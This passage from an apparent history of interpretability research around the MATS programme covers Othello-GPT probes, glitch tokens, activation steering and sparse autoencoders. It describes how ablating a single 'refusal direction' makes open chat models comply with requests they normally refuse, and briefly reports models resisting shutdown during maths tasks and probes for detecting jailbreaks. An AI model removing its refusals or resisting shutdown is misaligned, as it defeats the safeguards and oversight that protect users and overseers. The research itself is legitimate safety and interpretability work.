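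To see how much of the head's behavior they had explained, the researchers removed everything it did except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the whole head. This gave the 77% figure that Nanda cited in his debate with the skeptics.

### Directions for sentiment and refusal

Other researchers working with Nanda looked for directions in a model's activations that stand for a whole concept. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists 46 publications, counting some workshop and conference versions of the same paper separately. One is *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), whose lead author was Curt Tigges. If a model represents sentiment linearly, there is a vector v for which the dot product

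s = x · v

is high when the activation x comes from positive text and low when it comes from negative text.

Nanda recommends an exercise that shows beginners how to find such a direction. They collect 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, run GPT-2 Small on them, and average the residual stream in a middle layer over each set. The direction is the difference:

v = average(happy) − average(sad)

They then add v to the residual stream while the model writes and have another language model rate whether the text becomes happier. If it does, the direction can influence the output. But the model might not normally use this direction to process sentiment. A further test is to scale the vector to length 1, call it r, and remove it from every activation:

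x′ = x − (x · r) r

For example, if x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then x′ = (0, 4). If removing the direction makes the model much worse at telling positive text from negative, the model was probably relying on it.

Scholars in Nanda's stream used this kind of removal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They found a direction involved in refusing requests. Removing it took little compute and made openly available chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. The finding helps researchers understand refusals, but it also shows how easily someone with a model's weights can bypass them.

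Nanda also coauthored *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which used sparse probes. A sparse probe predicts a property of the input from only a few neurons, so if it succeeds, those neurons carry information about the property. ML Anthology doesn't record which of his papers came from MATS. The studies of docstrings and permutation groups came from MATS, as did several projects on sparse autoencoders.

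### Two projects from summer 2024

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, which MATS lists among the papers by its summer 2024 scholars, took up the dispute over permutation networks. Chughtai's team had concluded that such a network multiplies matrices, and Stander's team that it compares cosets. The scholars Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and Jacob Drori worked with Jason Gross on an explanation that would reconcile the two. They found that the networks were approximately equivariant in each input, meaning that certain changes to an input produce matching changes in what the network computes.

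They tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Accuracy can be measured by running the network on all 14,400 pairs of the 120 permutations of five objects, but a proof based on a correct explanation can be faster because it can treat many pairs alike. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, which supports their explanation for those networks. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

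Another scholar, Maximilian Li, worked with Philip Quirke and others on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which some moves can't be undone. They found a plan inside the network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. Training had also rewarded the network for sometimes pacing in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra computation before it made a move that couldn't be undone.

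### What alumni reported

In an analysis of MATS alumni that the program published in September 2024, 68% said they had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. Forum posts range from short notes to full studies, so this figure is not a good measure of the research's quality.

Rocket and colleagues also asked mentors what their scholars could achieve within a year. Mentors thought 43 of the 56 scholars they assessed could be first author of a paper at a top conference. These are predictions by mentors who had chosen the scholars themselves, though the mentors may well be good judges.

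MATS later followed up on the 36 scholars in the 2024 extension, using 16 responses to a survey near the end of the extension, 18 surveys and interviews about five months later, and discussions with staff. MATS reported that about 75% had published their results in some form, including code and forum posts, and that 61% were working full-time on AI safety. Three of the 18 people in the later survey were unemployed. With so few responses, one person's answer can change a percentage by more than five points.

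A larger, voluntary survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes 106 of them and warns that they were probably more engaged and successful than alumni in general. About 64% of the 106 had published something since the program, and a third had a paper at a top conference.

| Most recent program | Respondents | Any publication | Top conference paper |
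|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 and extension | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Summer 2025 and extension | 33 | 12 | 6 |

*Apply to MATS 8.0* gives 22 August as the end of the summer 2025 research phase, so some respondents had had little time to publish. The difference between these groups therefore doesn't mean that the program got worse.

The employment figures don't show how many alumni went to each kind of employer, because the categories overlap and lack clear definitions. In the summer 2025 extension group, 94% count as working at an AI safety organization and 100% as working at a leading AI laboratory.

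Survey respondents also described how MATS had helped them, most often mentioning research or technical skills (32), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). According to the analysis, connections and credentials mattered more than skills, although skills were the most common single answer. More recently, MATS has said that 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, without explaining how it calculated that figure.

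### What they might have done otherwise

These figures don't show what the same people would have done without MATS, which selected them partly because they already seemed capable of research. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they would otherwise be doing, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said work at a technology company on something other than alignment. One mentor said that at least one of their scholars probably had an offer from someone else in the program.

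A more informative study would compare scholars with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Nanda's training phase offers a possible comparison group, since 20 people completed part of the same process without going on to Berkeley. The comparison would be imperfect because he picked the pairs with the best sprints, and it couldn't measure the effect of the training itself, which both groups received. The surveys covered only people MATS had accepted, so they can't be used to make this comparison.

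### Whether MATS steered people toward interpretability

In winter 2023–24, 44% of scholars worked on interpretability. It featured in 52% of scholars' final talks, and mechanistic interpretability featured in 37%. Nanda's 10 scholars made up about a sixth of the program. Rocket and colleagues estimated that there were only about 500 technical AI safety researchers, and worried that a program with around 60 scholars could unintentionally change what the field worked on. They planned to have fewer mechanistic interpretability mentors and more work on testing, supervising and controlling models.

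A commenter who worked in AI policy thought MATS should take on many more governance mentors. MATS had pointed to scholars' research interests to explain why so many wanted to join AI companies. The commenter replied that MATS was partly responsible for those interests, since it picked both the mentors and the scholars. Ryan Kidd, who coauthored the retrospective, answered that governance mentors were hard to find. MATS had approached seven people for summer 2023, only one of whom was interested, and then contacted 25 more for later programs.

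This is a reasonable explanation for the shortage of governance mentors, but not for the balance among technical subjects, which MATS itself thought it could change. Applicant demand also affected that balance, because mechanistic interpretability was popular with both applicants and mentors. Nobody has shown how many applicants would have chosen another subject if there had been fewer places in mechanistic interpretability.

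Nanda came to share some of the concern. A summary of Wiblin's July 2025 interviews with him describes mechanistic interpretability as probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Nanda called it "an enormous nerd snipe", a problem so absorbing that it draws technical people away from other things. The summary also attributes its popularity to having better teaching materials than newer areas of safety and needing less computing power than most machine-learning research. Nanda's own guides and ARENA's tutorials are part of the reason the teaching materials are better.

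He didn't conclude that newcomers should avoid mechanistic interpretability, because he thought AI safety as a whole had far too few people for its importance and some people were much better suited to this work than to anything else. The surveys don't establish what his stream's scholars would otherwise have done, so it remains unclear whether the stream drew good researchers away from other areas.

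### The stream in 2025 and 2026

By then, Nanda's teaching had also changed. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page, since mid-2024 he has grown more doubtful about fully reverse-engineering models and more optimistic about practical uses of interpretability. He does less basic science and more of what he calls model biology, the study of a model's broader traits and behaviors. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes his DeepMind team's similar move to problems on which researchers can measure progress using current models.

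Nanda now tells people to try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking at activations. His example in the interviews with Wiblin was a study of models that resisted being shut down while solving mathematics problems. His DeepMind colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan explained the behavior without using the field's more complicated tools. He read the reasoning the models wrote before answering and found that they were trying to finish the problems. When he changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown was more important, they stopped resisting.

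The stream's projects changed accordingly. In summer 2025, some scholars studied why training a model to write buggy code can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, while others looked for new ways to interpret models that reason at length before answering. Nanda still accepted work on basic science but held it to a higher standard. He thought sparse autoencoders were useful but warned applicants against spending time on them when a simpler method would do.

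The selection process has stayed much the same. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced five weeks of online training for about 32 people, from 2 February to 6 March 2026. About eight would continue to a 12-week in-person program from 1 June to 21 August. Nanda has now worked with about 60 scholars.

For most other mentors, MATS introduced a central review of applications in 2026. A language model filtered out applicants who clearly fell short and helped score the rest. In the track for experimental research, research skills made up half of the score, and MATS multiplied that half by 0.6 for applicants whose experience was only distantly related to the projects they wanted. This makes it harder for people from unrelated fields to get in than under Nanda's system, where applicants can show their ability on a new problem.

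The work has also become more expensive. Heimersheim and Janiak's docstring study, from the stream's winter 2022 cohort, used a four-layer model small enough to run on a free GPU. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* lists up to $16,000 a month in computing funds for technical participants.

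## Findings first published as forum posts

MATS scholars and other independent researchers often posted results on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum before writing a paper, if they wrote one at all. Nanda's grokking analysis, the discovery of a neuron that predicts "an", and an interim report on sparse autoencoders all appeared there first. Three results from 2023 also appeared there first: a simple way to read the board inside a game-playing model, a set of tokens that GPT models couldn't repeat, and a method for steering a model by adding a vector to its activations.

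### The board inside Othello-GPT

The first of these findings started from a paper by university researchers that used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own color, so one move can change tiles far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of tile names, such as "A4", with no mention of a board, and learned to predict the next move.

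Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any game that opened on C5 (one of the four possible first moves), still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each tile's state (black, white or empty) from the residual stream. A linear probe learns one direction per state and picks the state whose direction best matches the activations. Its error rate never fell below 20%, while a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, reached 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

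Nanda found this worrying because much of his approach to interpretability assumed that models represent features as directions. He spent about 20 hours on the problem over a weekend. He had an employer by then, but he described the work as a personal project, and the later paper lists him as independent.

Neel Nanda noticed that some neurons in Othello-GPT fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was about to move, and to the opposite colors when White was. The model predicts moves for both players, and it represented each disc as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move.

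### Why the coding matters

Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's color is then the product s × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white:

| Player to move | t | Owner of the disc | s | s × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | Black | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | 1 | White | −1 | −1 (white) |
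| White | −1 | White | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | −1 | Black | −1 | 1 (black) |

A linear probe can only add s and t with fixed weights, and no weighted sum has the right sign in all four rows. A high s means black on Black's turns and white on White's, so over a whole game it gives no information about color by itself. A nonlinear probe can compute the product with just two ReLU neurons:

s × t = ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − 1

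Nanda suspected that Li's nonlinear probe had learned something like this, computing the color itself from two features that the model stored linearly. He later learned that Chris Olah had predicted this, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's coauthors, had expected a truly nonlinear representation.

Nanda trained one linear probe on Black's turns and another on White's. Both were nearly perfect, and each was almost the negative of the other. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes on both players' turns with the new labels. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer, for the model trained on random games:

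| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | Not tested | 0.4% |

### Changing the board

To check whether the model used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc's color changed. They then compared the N legal moves on the new board with the model's top N predictions, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The average was 0.06 on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the model was applying the rules to positions unlike any it had trained on.

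Nanda could make the same change by adding a single vector:

x′ = x + αv

where x is the residual stream, v is the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty", and α sets the strength. In his post he had used a slightly different version, which reversed the stream's existing component along the "mine" direction. He tested it on only a few positions, had to adjust the strength by hand, and called this the weakest part of the investigation.

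The paper included the missing benchmark. Changing a disc's color by adding vectors produced an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 for no edit. Erasing a disc produced an average of 0.02 errors.

Andrew Lee of the University of Michigan ran all the experiments in the paper and found a limit to the explanation that the model works out the board and then the legal moves. If it always did, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. But from about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common toward the end. As the board fills up, an empty tile is more likely to be a legal move, so the model may also use shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, which suggests that it uses both the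 board and shortcuts.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently tested the idea with linear edits. It found that the linear representation of the board affected predictions at certain layers, and that the model seemed to develop and use this representation about halfway through the network.

Nanda cautioned against assuming the same of language models. Othello is far simpler than the world that text describes, and Othello-GPT has little else to use its capacity for. He thought the work proved that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn a model of what produced its data, but he left open how often this happens in practice.

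### Tokens that GPT models couldn't repeat

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made their discovery by accident during two months of work at MATS, while developing a method for finding prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. Gradient descent needs small steps, which discrete tokens don't allow, so the method adjusts embeddings and keeps them close to those of real tokens.

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) wanted to know whether tokens with similar embeddings had related meanings. They used k-means clustering, which divides points into groups so that each point is close to its group's average, or centroid. They then looked up the token nearest each centroid, expecting it to fit the group's theme. Instead, the same strange strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Most didn't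 belong to the group whose centroid they were closest to.

Many of these tokens had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The pair had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest embedding vectors.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins searched the web for unusual GPT tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", found nothing substantial, and asked ChatGPT about them. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". When they told it to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182". An older GPT-3 model responded to such tokens with evasions, insults and invented spellings.

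To find more anomalous tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat every token in its vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, which they then gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 tokens. About 241 were mostly fragments of ordinary words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics", and the other 133 or so were truly strange.

The likely cause is that the vocabulary was built from different text than the models were trained on. It came from scraped web pages, where strings from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs were apparently common enough to get their own tokens. OpenAI trained the models on more carefully selected text. If a string hardly ever appeared there, the model had little chance to learn what to do with its token.

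Rumbelow and Watkins called this explanation partial. They had no good argument for why such tokens should be near the center, and in GPT-2 XL they tended to be as far from it as possible. A later reviewer on LessWrong considered the basic mechanism settled: the model had mapped tokens it rarely or never saw in training to more or less random features. Land and Bartolo have since studied such tokens systematically.

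### Steering GPT-2 XL

Alex Turner and his coauthors wanted to change a model's behavior without training it or rewriting the prompt. Their forum post used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. To make its text more loving, they used these steps:

1. Run the model on "Love" and save the residual stream just before layer 6. Do the same for "Hate".
2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result is the steering vector.
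3. Run the model on a new prompt, such as "I hate you because". Just before layer 6, add five times the steering vector, starting at the beginning of the prompt.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and generate text.

The model continued the prompt with "you're a coward" without the vector and "you're a wonderful person" with it. Other researchers had already steered language models by adding vectors, but had found those vectors through optimization. Turner's method needed only a pair of prompts, so trying a new idea took minutes.

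The team also tested whether steering damaged the model. They measured perplexity, a measure of error that falls as a model gives a text more probability. A "wedding" vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings and left it about the same on other sentences. The post's examples were weaker evidence because, as the team acknowledged, they had picked the best of three.

Several attempts to steer the model failed. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced rather unloving text. After about an hour of trying, the team hadn't found a vector that made the model write French. The effect of scaling a vector was also hard to predict. An "anger" vector multiplied by 2,000 left the model coherent, while a wedding vector multiplied by 100 ruined its output. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before processing it, which explains why a huge vector needn't ruin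 the output, but not why the smaller one did. One reader pointed out that "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation both suggest someone preoccupied with weddings, so the difference between them might not represent anything natural.

The team then wrote a paper, *Activation Addition* (2023). One coauthor, Gavin Leech, logged 190 hours on it. The team announced the paper on LessWrong in *ActAdd*, saying they had added a few systematic tests. They later retitled it *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* and reported state-of-the-art results in changing negative text to positive. That version lists Turner and David Udell as independent researchers, alongside coauthors at MATS, Anthropic and elsewhere.

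In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over many pairs of prompts, much as Nanda's beginner exercise on sentiment does. A vector from a single pair includes every difference between the two prompts, and averaging should cancel many of the unintended ones. The researchers added the vector at every position after the user's prompt and tested it on Llama 2 Chat with multiple-choice questions about behaviors such as making up facts. The 2024 study of refusals by Nanda's scholars took a related approach.

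### What readers did with the posts

Publishing a result as a forum post gave it a public date and let other people start working on it immediately. Between 6 and 26 February 2023, at least five more posts discussed the unusual tokens, including two follow-ups by Rumbelow and Watkins and a proposed mechanism for GPT-2. Searches for similar tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appeared that spring, and a post on DeepSeek's models followed in 2025. OpenAI seems to have reacted too, since by 14 February ChatGPT no longer behaved oddly on the original tokens.

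Listing failures was useful because readers could try to fix them. One reader of the steering post built a French vector from sentences that begin in English and switch to French partway through. The vector made GPT-2 Small produce text that looked like French but wasn't very coherent. Turner tried it on GPT-2 XL and also got poor French. He pointed out that the method added 56 vectors at once and might simply be overwriting the model's activations.

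Another reader doubted that subtracting "Hate" was necessary and ran a blind trial with himself as judge. He preferred the output from "Love" alone 15 times and the output from the pair 12 times, and he found each more coherent 13 times. This contradicts the team's experience, but one judge and so few trials can't settle the question. Turner replied that the team had noticed the advantage of pairs early on but had no experiment he could cite. A conventional paper would probably have left out the claim or included a test of it.

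Commenters also caught small mistakes, though nobody had to correct them. In the Othello post, Nanda wrote that he had trained his probe on layer 6 and, in hindsight, should have trained it on layer 6. A reader asked whether he meant layer 4, but copies of the post still contain the original sentence.

### Missing comparisons and prior work

The most critical comment on the steering post came from Dan H, who asked for a more thorough discussion of earlier research. He had at first misread the formatting and thought the related work section ended after two paragraphs. But he also had a specific concern about *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which the post covered in one sentence in a footnote. That paper added and subtracted differences between a model's weights before and after extra training.

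Turner answered that the two methods were very different, because his method changed activations and needed no extra training. Another commenter agreed that it therefore took far less compute, but thought a reviewer would reasonably ask for a direct comparison, for example on reducing toxic text. The post didn't include one. Turner and his coauthors added a paragraph on the earlier work and made the section easier to find.

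One participant then suggested treating a LessWrong post as a journal submission, with the comments as its peer review. A critic replied that most people with the expertise to raise such points had stopped commenting, partly because of the kind of response Dan H got. If he was right, specialists' silence on other posts doesn't mean they agreed. People can also publish on a forum without answering objections first, and readers usually know who wrote a post, whereas blind review hides the author's name.

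The post on strange tokens had a similar gap. One reader said a 2019 paper on finding prompts that trigger a chosen output had already done the same thing. Another replied that the paper didn't seem to have found the strange tokens, which were the new part. A literature search before publication would have separated the method from the discovery of the tokens.

Academics sometimes cited posts. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* cites a post by Nanda, and Nanda's paper with Lee and Wattenberg cites one by Turner. But MATS counts only 18 citations for the token post, while Nanda counted more than 100 for his grokking paper in under a year. A reader of the steering post said people in his reading group at DeepMind were confused that there was no formal preprint.

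The Othello paper appeared in December 2023 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the question to several language models and credited the workshop version. Nanda thought that version was more rigorous than his post but terser and less fun, and he recommended reading both.

### Whether to publish at all

All three posts assumed that interpretability results should be public. On 21 April 2023, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* asked whether such findings might advance AI capabilities faster than AI safety. The post was partly prompted by a paper on a network design called H3. Some AI safety researchers on Twitter saw H3 as a capabilities advance that had come out of interpretability.

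The worry is that someone who understands why a network works can better guess how to improve it. Basic discoveries would be the riskiest, because they apply to many networks. The post recommended comparing how much each result would help alignment with how much it would help capabilities, but gave no general rule.

An earlier essay, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, had made a stronger case for secrecy. It supported interpretability research but urged people to keep their work private if it could significantly advance the most capable systems. To reduce the downsides of secrecy, it suggested that researchers at different organizations could form a network, promise not to use their insights to advance such systems, and share freely within it. The essay mainly aimed to persuade people that there was a tradeoff, even if openness turned out to be the better choice.

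One commenter on the April post doubted that interpretability needed special caution. He argued that researchers can hold back a result they strongly suspect will advance capabilities, but that this applies to any kind of research. Physicists had reason to keep quiet about specific findings on nuclear fission, but he saw no comparable reason to be wary of interpretability in general.

Another commenter wanted more restraint, arguing that improving a system seems easier than understanding it and that far more people have an incentive to improve it. Openness might bring in new researchers, the commenter added, but invitation-only workshops could do that with less risk.

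In another exchange, one side expected interpretability to push developers toward models that people could understand. The other replied that someone could build a powerful system out of well-understood parts and still not understand the whole.

How often interpretability improves models is partly an empirical question. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford's website, credits close study of attention mechanisms with several fundamental improvements. It counts informal analysis as interpretability, a much broader definition than reverse-engineering circuits. Evidence that interpretability improves models worries some people, but the essay treats such improvements as a goal and urges researchers to look for methods that lead from analysis to better models.

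Secrecy would also have been harder for independent researchers and small groups than for a team at a company, which can discuss a result internally. When someone asked how restricted sharing would work outside a single organization, a commenter who favored it had no good answer for these researchers. They might need a version of LessWrong on which authors could choose their readers.

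## Sparse autoencoders outside the large labs

In 2022, the small AI safety company Conjecture had a policy of publishing quick, rough results so that others could use them early. That December, its researchers Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. People outside the company reimplemented the experiment the following summer, and one group wrote a conference paper based on the method.

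### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many standard methods for finding structure in activations return at most one direction per dimension, so they can't find all the features of a network with superposition. Sharkey and his coauthors expected only a few features to be active at any one time, which would make the problem easier. In *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), Robert Huben gives the example of an activation equal to 2 × "royal" + 0.5 × "male" + 3 × "young", which a researcher could read as "prince".

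A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions fᵢ and rebuilds each activation x as a weighted sum of them:

cᵢ = ReLU(mᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here mᵢ is a vector that detects feature i, bᵢ is a threshold (usually negative), and cᵢ is the resulting weight. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ cᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, and α sets the strength of that penalty.

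Suppose that x = (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.1, some possible weights give these losses:

| Weights | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

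Two sets of weights rebuild x exactly, and the penalty is smaller for the one that uses a single direction. But the lowest loss comes from a weight slightly below 5, because shrinking the weight slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Sharkey later listed this systematic undershooting among the method's flaws.

### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Conjecture first tested the method on artificial data. The researchers drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features, mixed about five of them into each data point, and trained the autoencoder only on the mixtures. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

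To score the result, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest dictionary direction, then averaged these values. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely with dictionaries one to eight times as large as the true set, and across a nearly tenfold range of sparsity penalties. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might rebuild the data well using the wrong directions, as it did when the penalty was too low.

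They then tried a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. They had no known features to compare against, so they checked whether dictionaries of different sizes agreed, reasoning that dictionaries that had found the true features would match, while wrong ones could differ in many ways. The dictionaries often contained quite different directions. They very tentatively estimated that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, in which case the method could take more compute than training the model itself. Sharkey later regretted publishing that number because people read too much into it. He strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

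Tristan Hume of Anthropic commented that his team was already working on very similar things and also had clearer results on synthetic data than on real data. Sharkey estimated that the report had probably brought this kind of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months.

### A paper from EleutherAI's Discord server

Conjecture had shared its findings but not its code, which was proprietary. In June 2023, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the artificial-data experiment and released code that anyone could extend. Huben wrote his explainer the same month, with help from Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham.

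Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and Aidan Ewart then worked under the supervision of Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research. Cunningham was in the summer 2023 MATS cohort, and Ewart was also at the Bristol AI Safety Centre. The group had a public thread on EleutherAI's Discord server and invited new collaborators. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied computing power through EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave the group credits for its models. Riggs and Huben had grants.

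*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the residual streams of two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single A40 GPU. Each autoencoder used the same vectors to detect features and to rebuild the activation, which halved the memory needed.

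GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature from five pieces of text that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation on each token of ten more pieces, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The first five features in one dictionary averaged about 0.31, which means many descriptions were rough.

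The researchers compared 150 features from each of several methods. Their baselines were the residual stream's individual dimensions, random directions, and two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The autoencoder's features scored far higher in early layers. By layer 4, they scored about the same as ICA's, and in the last layer they offered little improvement.

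The comparison also depended on how the team combined the texts. In July, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* had reported that features from an early residual-stream dictionary scored no higher than single dimensions on a mixture of strong and random texts, although they scored higher on each kind separately. Some dimensions stay active throughout a passage full of numbers, so a description such as "numeric values" raises the mixed score by separating that passage from random text, even though it doesn't predict which tokens in the passage activate the dimension most.

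### Testing the features on name prediction

A good description doesn't show that the model uses a feature, so Cunningham and his coauthors also tested their dictionaries on Redwood's name-prediction task. They took a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". At one layer of Pythia-410M, they changed selected features to the values they had on the second sentence:

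x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

where cⱼ is feature j's weight on the original sentence and c̄ⱼ its weight on the altered one. They used ACDC, the automated circuit-search tool, to choose which features to change first, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. The sparse dictionaries needed fewer changes than PCA to get equally close, and the changes were smaller. A dictionary trained without the penalty did not have this advantage.

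This test used 50 examples of one simple task. Sparser dictionaries also lost more information, so even changing all their features left a larger gap. In Pythia-70M, replacing layer 2's activations with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. The method had mixed success on MLPs, where many dictionary features never activated.

Some features were easy to understand. One responded mostly to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's". The paper appeared at ICLR 2024 with a new author order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

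In October 2023, Anthropic published a paper that applied the method to the MLP of a one-layer model. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on 8 billion tokens, compared with the community team's 10 million. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben treated the two papers as a form of replication, since both teams had found interpretable features in different parts of different models.

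### Open dictionaries and tools

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, so people could study these features without first training their own. He trained the autoencoders while in Nanda's winter 2023–24 MATS stream. The download page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, lists about 25,000 features per layer and training on 300 million tokens. The Manifund Regranting Program, its donors and Lightspeed Grants funded the work.

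Bloom said each autoencoder took about three hours to train. A week earlier, one with 50,000 features had taken him 20 hours, and that run might have cost about $10 on a rented GPU. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions raised its loss from 3.3 to at most about 3.6. Bloom initially credited part of the improvement to a technique for reviving features that never activate, but within a day a reader found a mistake in his code for it. He reran the experiments and concluded that the autoencoders were still quite good, but that some of the improvement he had credited to the technique came from using fewer features.

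Bloom also wrote SAELens, a library for training autoencoders and analyzing existing ones. *SAE Lens* (2024) lists him and David Chanin as maintainers and directs users to tutorials and a Slack group. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, added Bloom's dictionaries soon after he released them. Visitors could read the text that activated a feature, write an explanation of the feature and leave comments. The site's developer pointed Bloom to a feature in layer 5 that responded to astronomy.

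Neuronpedia added GPT-2 Small dictionaries from Apollo Research in May 2024 and from OpenAI in June. It also has tools for searching features and using them to steer a model. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, a paper from Bloom's MATS cohort, came with dictionaries and a Colab notebook. A newcomer could therefore start with a feature in a web browser, load its dictionary in a notebook and test the feature with an ablation. Bloom suggested starter projects, such as finding features that tend to occur together or cases where a feature's top examples are misleading about what it does.

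### Disappointing comparisons with simple probes

Two negative results in 2025 came from researchers who had helped make sparse autoencoders popular. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels led the first, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in Nanda's MATS stream. They and their colleagues trained probes on autoencoder features and compared them with ordinary probes in conditions where they expected the features to help, but the features did not consistently improve performance. The features had also seemed promising for finding badly labeled data and misleading patterns in datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

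*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how two researchers, who had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform other methods, were at first misled by promising results. The improvements disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the second result. They wanted a probe that could detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's refusals) that were not in the probe's training data. If the dictionary contained the model's real concepts, a probe using only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

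The researchers trained probes on 4,046 examples, using a chat model with 9 billion parameters, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, including new jailbreaks. Some test prompts contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as putting the text in capitals. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

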